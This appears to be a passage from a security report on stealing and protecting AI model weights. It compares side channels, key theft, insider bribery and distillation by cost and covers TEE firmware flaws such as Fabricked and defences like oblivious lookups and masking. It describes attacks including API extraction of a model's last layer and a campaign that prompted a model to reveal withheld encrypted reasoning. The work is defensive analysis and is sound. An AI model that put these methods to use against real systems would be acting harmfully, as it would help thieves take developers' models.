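The comparison counts bits but doesn't measure how hard each one is to extract. Spielman and colleagues observe that programmers have hardened cryptographic libraries against side channels but have not done the same for machine-learning libraries. Each bit of a key may therefore be far harder to extract than each bit of a model. It would have to be over four billion times harder to offset the difference in size, and the researchers who broke attestation with an interposer needed only one signing operation. An owner gets more protection by making a stolen key useless, for instance by replacing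 keys quickly. If a key exists for only a few seconds, an attacker may get only one chance to record it.

Compression narrows the gap only slightly. At four bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model is still about a billion times larger than the key, and a functional copy with only one billion four-bit weights is 16 million times larger. The argument is weak for small models. The decision tree in the table is only about 12 times the size of a key, so an attacker may find it just as easy to copy the tree directly.

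### What different attackers can afford

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Attackers in each category have all the abilities of those in lower categories. The last column of the table below is this report's own assessment for the top three categories.

| Category | Who belongs to it | Side-channel work within reach |
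|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Key theft by a published method, if they can get at the hardware; copies of small models |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | The same, with attacks prepared in advance for several processors |
| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority | New channels and methods, developed for one target |

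An OC5 operation may have around 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget would cover the $33 million needed to analyse 200,000 noise-free traces of a large model, but not the cost of analysing trillions of traces. A state with that much money would do better to spend it on stealing keys, human agents, or research into a better method.

RAND itself warns that budgets can mislead. States reuse their tools, so one more attack costs them much less than developing it from scratch. This applies especially to side channels, where the preparation for one processor works against every customer who uses that processor.

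The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are. RAND assigns each protection to the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against. It requires protection against the simplest attacks on stray emissions at the fourth level, and advanced measures against side channels only at the fifth. That suggests RAND expected the more sophisticated attacks to come from top-priority state operations.

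RAND's assessment now looks too optimistic for memory-bus attacks. A disgruntled employee of a hosting company, whom RAND places in its OC3 category, could afford the cheap interposers of 2025 and might already have access to the server. RAND did caution that feasibility could change substantially over time.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, applies the same five categories to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 ways to steal it. Some of these insights are so compact that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal them. A model's architecture is one example. Like a cryptographic key, it is small enough to leak through a low-bandwidth side channel, but a thief may not need a side channel to get it.

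### Whether AI lowers the cost of expertise

Much of the preparation consists of writing and adjusting code, which language models do well. Dipta and colleagues had language models write small test programs for known side-channel attacks, including Prime+Probe and Spectre, which tricks a processor into running the wrong instructions ahead of time. Their system produced a working program in under four minutes for $1.25.

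The low price excludes the knowledge the researchers supplied. In one experiment, they gave a single AI agent measuring tools but no reference material on the attack, and all ten of its attempts failed. It put instructions in the wrong places, then attributed the failure to noise or the processor's defences when nothing leaked. With the reference material, half the attempts worked, and with a second agent to check the first one's work, seven in ten did. The system had produced the reference material by comparing failed programs with existing working ones, so it depended on earlier expert work. An attempt counted as a success even if it recovered only half of a test secret.

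The three language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones with stronger cyber skills may need less help. The experiment did not involve a TEE or a neural network.

In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to find new side channels in Apple's iOS. A language model reads the iOS documentation and proposes measurements that might reveal what a user is doing. A separate step then checks each proposal, since the model may make things up. The system found 39 previously unreported measurements available to an ordinary app. It identified with 95% accuracy which of 100 apps was open, without using any channels known from earlier iOS studies. The researchers reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026.

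Xu and colleagues excluded attacks that directly measure caches, power or electromagnetic emissions, which they say would need different measurements and checks. There is less evidence for physical channels. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) states that AI agents reduce the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. Its example is AgentSCA, a 2023 system in which a language model writes measurement scripts from a hardware description and refines them using the results.

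AI assistance shortens an attack most when preparation takes up most of the time. Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare and ten days to measure, and AI cuts the preparation to a week. The total falls from 190 days to 17. If the measurement takes 44 years, the same saving barely changes the total (own example). For now, AI assistance therefore helps more with stealing a key or copying a small model than with reading out a large one. That would change if an AI system found a way to recover deep layers without the exponential growth in traces, but neither Dipta and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues looked for one.

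## What a stolen model is worth and what other ways of getting it cost

An attacker who could extract a model through a side channel might still prefer another method, such as bribing an employee, exploiting a flaw that gives full access to the TEE, or training their own model on the target model's answers. American developers accuse several Chinese companies of using this last method on a very large scale.

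### The attacker's decision

An attacker can compare the routes to a model by their expected gain:

G = p × V(t) − C

Here p is the chance of success, V(t) is the value of what the attacker gets, at the time t when they get it, and C is the total cost, including staff, equipment and the expected penalty for getting caught. A side-channel attack is worthwhile only if its expected gain is positive and higher than that of every other way of getting the model.

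Suppose, using invented figures, that a side-channel attack costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of delivering weights worth $10 million. Its expected gain is $1 million. If distillation costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of delivering a copy worth $4 million, its expected gain is $2.2 million, so distillation is the better choice. For an attacker who already has the copy, the exact weights would add only $6 million, and a 30% chance of that is worth $1.8 million, less than the $2 million cost of the side-channel attack.

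### Why training cost is a poor measure

A thief gains only the difference in value between the stolen model and the best alternative, which may be an open-weight model that anyone can download. If a free model does the job equally well, the stolen one is worth nothing to the thief, however much the owner spent on it. The thief also needs chips to run the model and customers willing to buy from a thief. Rakin's article in Computer Architecture Today justifies protecting models by their training cost, which it puts at more than $100 million for GPT-4 and over five times as much for GPT-5, but these figures don't measure what a thief would gain.

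A stolen model can also be worth more than it cost to train. A criminal who learns how to get past a fraud detector may gain far more than the bank spent on training it.

Published training costs aren't always comparable either. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data the company obtained through distillation.

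### How quickly the value falls

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A thief who needs more than four months to steal a model may therefore end up with one no better than they could download.

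If the stolen model is worth a fixed amount v per month until open models catch up after L months, its value on arrival is

V(t) = v × (L − t)

The table assumes an advantage of $50 million a month (own arithmetic).

| Time from release to theft | Value if open models catch up in 4 months | Value if they take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $350 million |
| 1 month | $150 million | $300 million |
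| 3 months | $50 million | $200 million |
| 6 months | $0 | $50 million |

The longer period may be more realistic for some uses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page later put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to the four-month estimate, the real gap would be nearly eight months.

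A stolen model may stay valuable after open models catch up, because it could help its new owner build the next one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each American model they distil, just as AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Exact weights also remain useful for finding inputs that fool the original model for as long as that model stays in service. The four-month estimate covers general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to a specialised model with no open equivalent.

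Distillation affects how fast stolen weights lose their value. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe it as the core of the accused companies' development strategy, and several of those companies publish their weights. If American developers stopped distillation, open models might take longer to catch up, and stolen weights would then keep their value longer (own inference).

### Buying answers through the public interface

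Customers of a language-model service could once recover some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in fees.

The last layer turns a fairly short list of hidden numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list had only one number, every set of scores would be a multiple of the same pattern, such as 2, 1, 3. With 1,024 hidden numbers, as in ada, every set is a mixture of 1,024 patterns. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out how many patterns there are and recover the layer, apart from a transformation that the scores can't determine. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

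The cheapest version of the attack worked because customers could raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities. The paper suggested that providers stop customers from doing both together. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack. Even before those changes, the attack could recover only the last layer, not a working model.

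Distillation needs only a model's text output, not scores or probabilities. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic disclosed larger campaigns in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives figures for Zhipu (Z.ai) and Xiaomi, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds a second campaign by DeepSeek.

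| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | The Straits Times |
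| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | Exame |

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) cites an earlier count for Alibaba, from a letter to US lawmakers, of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The periods overlap, so the two counts shouldn't be added together.

All these numbers come from a company that competes with the accused, and the counts measure requests, not how much the resulting models improved. The US agencies name six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but the case is not equally strong against each. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked a campaign to Moonshot AI in September. Moonshot AI had denied in July that it created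 its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

### What distillation costs and what it leaves out

A model's answers are cheap to buy. Uren reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% below official prices on a grey market of resellers, who share subscriptions among customers, collect free sign-up credits and sell records of their customers' conversations. Exame gives the official price of Anthropic's Fable model as $50 per million output tokens. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens, the output would have cost about $7.6 million at the official price, or $0.8 million to $2.3 million on the grey market. At 5,000 tokens each, the grey-market cost would have been $4 million to $11 million (own arithmetic, excluding the cost of input tokens and of training on the answers). However, some resellers charge for a frontier model and secretly supply a weaker one.

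A developer may not have to send the questions itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, probably to collect the conversations of the reseller's customers.

The buyer gets only what the provider chooses to show. Many models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and providers withhold this reasoning partly because it is so useful for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July 2026 attempt to obtain it. OpenAI's service sends the customer the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. In one method, the operators took the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to reveal it. They didn't have to break the encryption,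 because the service could decrypt the text. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* puts the peak at 16,000 requests over two days, from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI has since blocked this method but did not say how many requests succeeded.

Providers can also make their visible answers less useful for copying. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies recommend limiting the depth of reasoning shown to suspects, varying the style of answers and quietly sending suspects to weaker models. There is some evidence that resistance protects the model being defended. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills after safeguards degraded its attacks. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American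 company's best model, because they judged the safeguards there weaker. An owner who closes one route should therefore expect attackers to try the next cheapest.

### Insiders and stolen credentials

An insider can deliver the exact weights, which distillation can't. RAND's study of model weights lists 38 kinds of attack, including bribery, stolen passwords and tampering by suppliers, and most involve no side channel.

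A TEE hides the weights from the people who run the machine, but not from the model owner's staff who can read the original file or decide which programs the key management service trusts. Someone with stolen credentials for that service could approve their own program and receive the decryption key (own inference).

Customers' employees can also leak a model. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. The employee needed no technical skill beyond copying a file.

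The money an insider demands is probably a small concern compared with the risk of discovery, since a recruiter who approaches the wrong person may end the whole operation. A company with assets and managers in the victim's country has much more to lose from discovery than a foreign intelligence agency does.

### Fabricked and other flaws that break isolation

Some flaws let the host read a TEE's memory directly, instead of inferring its contents from timing or ciphertext. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes one in AMD's SEV-SNP that an attacker can exploit with software alone.

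AMD builds its server processors from several small chips. An interconnect called Infinity Fabric carries data between them and follows routing rules to send each request either to memory or to a device such as a network card. The motherboard's firmware sets some of these rules while the machine starts. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, because the host controls it, and relies on the security processor to check the result. The attack works as follows:

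1. The host installs modified firmware, which leaves out the commands that should lock the routing rules.
2. The host adds a device rule that covers the part of memory reserved for SEV-SNP's table of page owners. The fabric checks device rules before memory rules, so the new rule wins.
3. SEV-SNP starts, and the security processor writes the table's first entries. The fabric sends these writes to the wrong place, and they never reach memory.
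4. The security processor reports success, although the table is still full of zeros and does not stop the host from accessing protected pages.

The host can then read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine. Schlüter and colleagues used this access to switch on a debugging mode after the virtual machine had passed attestation, and to forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack has a 100% success rate and requires neither physical access nor running code inside the victim.

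A host with this access could presumably copy the decrypted weights of a model of any size before they go to the GPU, although the researchers didn't test this.

The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the first fix, for the EPYC 9005 series, came out on 26 November, and fixes for three older server series in December. AMD published its bulletin on 14 April 2026 and rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10. The rating includes harm to integrity but not to confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that the host can read the victim's memory.

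A dishonest host has no reason to install the fix, so the model's owner has to require it. AMD lists the minimum firmware version that an attestation report from a repaired machine should show, such as 5 for the EPYC 9005 series and 28 for the 9004. A key management service that rejects reports showing lower versions should be safe from this attack, because older firmware can't sign as a newer version.

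Researchers will probably find more flaws of this kind. *BREAKFAST* (2026) describes a second attack on AMD's interconnect and attributes it to several systemic weaknesses. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent, but its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a similar attack on Intel is therefore weak evidence that Intel's design is safer.

### A frontier model in a guarded data centre

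Applying the decision rule to three cases shows what the answer depends on. The figures are invented unless a source is named.

In the first case, a commercial rival wants a new frontier model that runs only in well-guarded data centres. The model would be worth $50 million a month to the rival for four months, until open models match it. A distilled copy would be worth 30% as much.

| Route | Arrives after | Value on arrival | Chance of success | Cost, with expected penalties | Expected gain |
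|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the weights through a side channel | Years | $0 | Any | $20 million | −$20 million |
| Stealing a key by attacking the host | 2 months | $100 million | 5% | $10 million | −$5 million |
| Bribing an insider | 2 months | $100 million | 10% | $15 million | −$5 million |
| Distillation | 1 month | $45 million | 80% | $10 million | $26 million |

Distillation is the most profitable route, even for a more valuable model. If the model is worth $500 million a month, the insider and stolen-key routes both become profitable, with expected gains of $85 million and $40 million, but distillation gains $350 million.

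The result depends much more on the chances of success. Using an insider would become the better choice if its chance of success exceeded 41%. A side channel could be the better choice only if it delivered the weights within four months. If it took two months, it would need a success rate above 46%, and published methods are far below that for a model of this size. The owner can also change the result by making distillation less effective. If the distilled copy had less than about 8% of the original's value, no route in the table would be worth its cost.

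### The same model on a customer's premises

Some customers want to run a frontier model on hardware they control, for example to keep their data inside their country. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE has proposed for this situation. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine meets conditions that the model's developer has signed. The machine obtains the decryption key through attestation, much as in the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Each launch needs a single-use challenge, and the key broker checks for revoked certificates. The developer can withdraw access later.

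OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Anyone can run the 91 public tests, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU, so they can confirm that the procedure's logic works but not that a particular machine is secure. The larger problem is that the key broker can't detect a report signed with a stolen attestation key, which a customer could extract with an interposer, as in TEE.fail. Withdrawing access would not help once the customer had copied the decrypted weights (own inference).

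AMD's exclusion of physical attacks also matters here. However, AMD explains in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that it released a fix for one such attack on its security processor as an extra precaution.

Suppose the customer has a 50% chance of stealing the key and getting the weights one month after release, when they are worth $150 million. The expected value of the weights is then $75 million. The work costs $2 million, and a 20% chance that the owner finds out and wins $100 million in damages adds an expected cost of $20 million. The expected gain is $53 million.

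Distillation also becomes easier, because an owner who can't see the queries can't ban accounts or degrade the answers. With a 90% chance of success and a cost of $3 million, distillation has an expected gain of $37.5 million, which in this case is less than the customer can expect to gain by stealing the key.

The margin is small, so changing any one of several assumptions can reverse it. Distillation becomes the better choice if the chance of stealing the key falls below 40%, if the chance of getting caught rises above about 36%, or if both routes take longer than about ten weeks. After that long, the exact weights have too little value left to justify the legal risk. An owner can use this by giving on-premises customers only models whose lead has nearly run out.

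A few undisturbed days give the customer most of the benefit of having ample time, since that is long enough to attack a key. Years of access would add little, because measuring all the weights of a deep model with a power probe would still take far too long with published methods.

### A small fraud detector

A bank's fraud detector might be a single decision tree that runs in a TEE on a rented server. Suppose a criminal who knew its rules could make an extra $200,000 a month until the bank retrained it, six months after introducing it. The theft takes the first month, so the exact rules would be worth $1 million over the remaining five. A rough copy would be worth $300,000. The criminal controls the server's host software and can submit test transactions.

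| Route | Value on arrival | Chance of success | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the tree's branches through a side channel | $1 million | 50% | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Copying the tree from its answers | $300,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Bribing an employee | $1 million | 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The side channel is the better option in this case. The assumed 50% is cautious compared with TrEEStealer's results, but a bank may notice thousands of odd transactions, and real fraud detectors often combine many trees, which would make extraction harder.

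The most important assumption is that the attacker controls the host. A dishonest hosting company already does, while an ordinary criminal has to break in first. If the break-in costs more than $300,000, bribing an employee is the better choice. The bank has two cheap ways to make the attack unprofitable. It can compile the tree without branches the host can observe, so that this attack cannot succeed. Or it can retrain the detector with new rules every two months, so that the criminal has only one month to use what they have learned and, on average, just recovers the cost.

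### When a state wants the exact weights

For some buyers, a distilled copy isn't even a partial substitute for the original, so the comparison with distillation doesn't apply to them. A state, for example, may want a model's most dangerous skills, which the service is designed to withhold. Zhipu's failure to copy Fable's cyber skills shows that providers also protect these skills best. With the exact weights, a state could try to train away the refusals and run the model where nobody can monitor its use or cut off access.

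Suppose the exact weights are worth $5 billion to a state, this value lasts for years, and a distilled copy is worth nothing. With the same costs and chances of success as for the guarded data centre, the state's expected gain is $485 million from using an insider and $240 million from a stolen key. Measuring the weights through a side channel would need a success rate of more than 10% to beat the insider. At this value, costs hardly matter, so a state limited to one route would choose the one most likely to succeed.

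But a rich state can try several routes at once. If the insider and the stolen key both fail, which happens 85.5% of the time when the two are independent, the state still wants the model. A $20 million side-channel programme would then break even with about a 0.5% chance of success (own arithmetic). This is the best argument for taking side channels on large models seriously, since nobody can show that a well-funded secret programme has less than a 0.5% chance of finding a better method.

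Reuse strengthens the argument, but only for some attacks. As an illustration, if an attack costs $20 million to develop and $100,000 per use, attacking one victim costs $20.1 million, while attacking 100 costs $300,000 each. Key theft fits this pattern because each new victim takes little work. An attacker can reuse a software flaw such as Fabricked only until someone else finds it and owners start to demand the fix. Interposer attacks can keep working as long as the processors stay in use, because Intel can't change the processors' memory encryption with an update. Reuse helps much less with measuring a large model's weights, because most of the work is in the measurements, which the attacker has to repeat for every victim.

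## What the defences cost and what they stop

Many of the leaks described so far can be fixed in software, and some of these fixes add almost no overhead. However, most of the fixes protect users' prompts. The owner of a large model has more to fear from stolen keys and forged attestation, which require other measures.

### Activation functions without branches

The attack on the insurance network worked because Intel's exp() function runs different instructions for different totals. A branch-free version runs the same instructions every time, so a host learns nothing by counting them.

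ReLU, the simplest case, replaces negative numbers with zero. A naive program tests each number and jumps to separate code if it is negative. The branch-free version always takes the larger of the number and zero, and one vector instruction can do this for 16 four-byte numbers at once, so the safe version is usually faster too. Umar and colleagues wrote such a version for SGX, though they note that PyTorch typically works this way already. They also secured the step in which a language model picks the highest-scoring token, which took less than 0.4% of the time needed to generate an answer.

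Spielman and colleagues found that some libraries calculate softmax and similar functions with branches, although these functions are considered safe because their formula is the same for every input. An owner therefore has to check the compiled program, and check it again after each update. Even then, layer sizes, repeated ciphertexts and power draw leak.

### Scanning the whole table

The simplest data-oblivious lookup reads every entry in the table. Suppose a table contains 7, 4, 9 and 5, and the program needs the third entry without revealing which one it selects. It multiplies that entry by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results to get 0 + 0 + 9 + 0 = 9. An observer sees four reads in the same order whichever entry the program selects. The program should keep the running total inside the processor until the end. If it wrote the total to memory after each entry, the ciphertext would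 change at the third one and reveal the selection (own inference).

The cost grows with the table. Umar and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, in an SGX enclave. Its embedding table has 50,257 rows of 1,024 numbers, so a scan reads about 206 megabytes for each token (own arithmetic, at four bytes per number). They compared scanning with two alternatives:

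- **Oblivious RAM (ORAM)** shuffles and re-encrypts data at every access, so the addresses reveal nothing about which item the program wanted. It reads only part of the table each time, but in their tests on recommendation systems it more than tripled the memory needed.
- **Hash embedding**, the method behind their SecEmb software, replaces the table with a small neural network that calculates each row from the token's number. Every token goes through the same matrix multiplications.

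The table gives times in milliseconds for a single request with a 256-token prompt.

| Method | Reading the prompt | Writing each token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 | 37.2 |
| Scanning the whole table | 534.7 | 57.1 |
| ORAM (the faster of two types) | 250.8 | 38.6 |
| Hash embedding | 190.0 | 38.9 |

Hash embedding added only 3% to 5%, but the researchers had to retrain the whole model to use it, and the model became slightly worse at predicting text. An owner who doesn't want to retrain can scan the table instead, and scanning adds proportionally less overhead in a larger model. It would add about 6.5% to the data the program reads for each token it writes with LLaMA-3 8B, and about 1.5% with the 70-billion-parameter version (own arithmetic, at two bytes per number). Long prompts would still be slow unless the program looked up all their tokens in one pass over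 the table.

Recommendation systems are harder to protect because they have many tables, some with millions of rows. The best combination of methods made two such systems 7.5 and 8.8 times slower. Both still answered in under 20 milliseconds, whereas scanning every table took 8 seconds on one and 45 seconds on the other.

### Tokenizers and experts

SecEmb assumes that tokenization happens on the user's own device. This removes the tokenizer leak without adding work for the provider's servers, and many providers already publish their tokenizers. A provider that tokenizes on its servers needs an oblivious tokenizer.

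Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's vocabulary into a data-oblivious map and found that lookups were 52 to 369 times slower than in an ordinary map, but still took only microseconds per token. They ran this test on a desktop processor outside TDX. At an assumed five microseconds per token, lookups would take five milliseconds for a 1,000-token prompt and half a second for a 100,000-token prompt (own arithmetic).

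The map needs entries of equal size, and the longest token takes up 128 bytes. A limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 tokens, but these made up 0.0018% of a large collection of Wikipedia text. A limit of eight bytes would exclude about 10% of the text's tokens. An option with less overhead is to arrange the ordinary table by a secret random rule, so that the attacker can't calculate where each token belongs. Hornetz and colleagues warn that other attacks might get around this.

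Hiding expert routing would take far more computation. The direct method is to run every expert for every token and discard the unwanted results. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses six of 64 experts, that means nearly 11 times as much expert computation (own arithmetic). Running the experts on a confidential GPU requires less computation, because the host can't watch the GPU's memory accesses through page faults.

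### Oblivious training

Training is also hard to protect efficiently if the program saves time by skipping calculations. In *TENNOR*, Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) trained networks with up to 325,000 outputs inside TDX. For each example, such networks update only the outputs that seem relevant, and the memory access pattern reveals which ones. TENNOR hides the selection with oblivious sorting and lookups.

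On the largest dataset, TENNOR processed a batch of 32 examples in 26 minutes, compared with 208 hours for a version built on a standard ORAM. TENNOR was 470 times faster, but it used 44 processor threads and the ORAM version could use only one. With eight threads, the speedup was 157-fold. The researchers estimate that one pass through the dataset would still take 24,364 hours, or almost three years. They didn't compare this with unprotected training, so it is unknown how much the protection slows training overall.

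Part of the delay arises because Qu and colleagues turned off compiler optimisation, in case the compiler put secret-dependent branches back. Their method does not cover timing or power attacks. An owner who trains an ordinary dense network has little need for the method, since dense matrix multiplication is already oblivious.

### Changes to the processor and platform

Software defences can only make a program's visible behaviour less informative. To limit what the host can see, the manufacturer has to change the processor or its firmware.

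| Measure | Channel it closes | What remains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding ciphertext from the host | Repeated ciphertexts, as seen by software | Interposers | In TDX and AMD's Zen 5 (off by default in Linux) |
| Restricting page-blocking calls | Page-fault traces | Cache and timing attacks | Proposal |
| Key identifiers in cache tags | Cache probes through a second address | Prime+Probe | Proposal |
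| Fresh encryption on each write | Repeated ciphertexts, even on the memory bus | Addresses on the bus | In SGX for PCs, now discontinued |
| Alarms for abnormal faults | Slow or intrusive attacks | Brief attacks | Proposal for TDX |

Hornetz and colleagues suggest the three proposals in the table but did not test them. TDX has no setting that stops the host from blocking pages. Some features rely on blocking, such as moving a running virtual machine to another computer, but many services never need them, so a model's owner could lose little by giving them up. Such a setting would also remove the page faults that TDXRay uses to time its cache measurements, though MWAIT-Probe, another of its measurements, can also be used to time them.

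TDXRay's Load+Probe measurement works because TDX doesn't let the cache hold two lines with the same physical address and different encryption keys. Both lines could stay in the cache if its tags, the labels it uses to find data, included the key's identifier. A six-bit identifier would add about 1% to the storage for each 64-byte line (own arithmetic), but the change would require new chips.

Fresh encryption has a much higher overhead. The old SGX for PCs also protected against replayed data, which required a tree of counters, and Umar and colleagues put its limit at 256 megabytes of protected memory. If every 64-byte line has an eight-byte counter and each counter higher in the tree covers eight below it, the counters add one-seventh to the memory, or about 290 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. In such a tree, a read may also have to check up to 12 levels, compared with eight for 256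 megabytes (own arithmetic). Weights don't change while a model runs, so a design could avoid most of this overhead by using fresh encryption only for data the program rewrites (own inference).

An alarm inside the confidential virtual machine would compare page faults and cache misses with their normal rates. It would have a good chance of detecting the six-hour search for TDXRay's vocabulary pages, which slowed the model about tenfold. Reading a single prompt afterwards takes a fraction of a second and would be easier to miss. Single-stepping is easy to notice because it takes 3.7 milliseconds per instruction, or almost four seconds for 1,000 instructions. Hornetz and colleagues point out that an ordinary time limit on a program can detect it.

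### Masking against power analysis

Masking splits a secret number into random parts and calculates with each part separately. To multiply a weight of 3 by an input of 5, a chip could pick the random number 10, add it to the weight to get 13, and calculate 13 × 5 = 65 and 10 × 5 = 50. The difference is 15, the correct product (own example). The random number changes every time, so an attacker who measures the power draw of either multiplication learns little about the weight. Real designs work with remainders, as partial shielding does, and keep the parts separate throughout the network.

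Masking splits each value into two parts, which at least doubles the number of multiplications. It also makes ReLU difficult to compute, because the sign of a total depends on both parts. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues explain in *No TPU Left Behind* (2026) that effective masking needs custom hardware, so owners can't add it to chips they already have.

Their alternative works on Google's Edge TPU, an existing chip for small devices. They train several versions of a layer's weights and choose one at random for each run. The chip can't branch, so it selects the version by multiplying the others by zero, as in the table scan. The networks ran 2.6 to 5.6 times slower, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

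Kurian and colleagues measured the leak with a statistical score that compares emissions for a fixed input with those for random inputs. A score below 4.5 counts as no detectable leak. They protected the first two layers of a version of EfficientNet, the network *BarraCUDA* attacked, and their scores fell by 71% and 49%. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker would need roughly 12 times and 4 times as many traces to see the same leak (own arithmetic). The protection made the network run 3.2 times slower.

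The strongest setting, tested on a small digit-recognition network, brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5, but the first layer's still reached 42. That test used 20,000 traces, while *BarraCUDA* collected up to 20 million, enough to raise the scores about 32-fold (own arithmetic). The attacker also needs only one version of each layer, because every version works (own inference). The method may be worthwhile on a device in a customer's hands if the model is small and speed isn't critical. For a large model in a data centre, guarding the building costs far less than running the model three times slower.

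### What the TEE itself costs

Measurements of how much a confidential GPU slows a language model differ widely. NVIDIA advertises inference performance of "up to 98%" of normal, but most of the losses in its own benchmark table are larger than 2%.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) is an independent comparison from Mozilla's Anonym. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the lower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5% (own arithmetic from the paper's results).

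| Source | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (vendor) | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | About 1–3% when well configured; 30–40% with standard software |

The sources used different models, software and GPUs, so the vendor's lower figures don't necessarily mean it chose favourable tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* found that the loss shrank as the GPU processed more data at once. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. The larger model reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode.

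*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains much of the variation. Its authors work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in a low figure, but they changed only the confidential mode between paired runs. In confidential mode, each command to start a kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and a test program that sent about 181 commands per token ran 2.4 times slower. When the researchers bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Bundling also makes it harder for the host to count a model's layers.

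Disabling the GPU's fine-grained timers can also slow down software that times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, because without a reliable timer it may pick a slower version. NVIDIA has helped adapt one such program to a different timer.

Eight GPUs at a combined $17.27 an hour cost about $151,000 a year. Replacing 3% of lost throughput would cost about $4,700 a year, and replacing 17.5% about $32,000 (own arithmetic). An owner can therefore save more by configuring the software well than by giving up the TEE's protection.

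### Limits on outbound data

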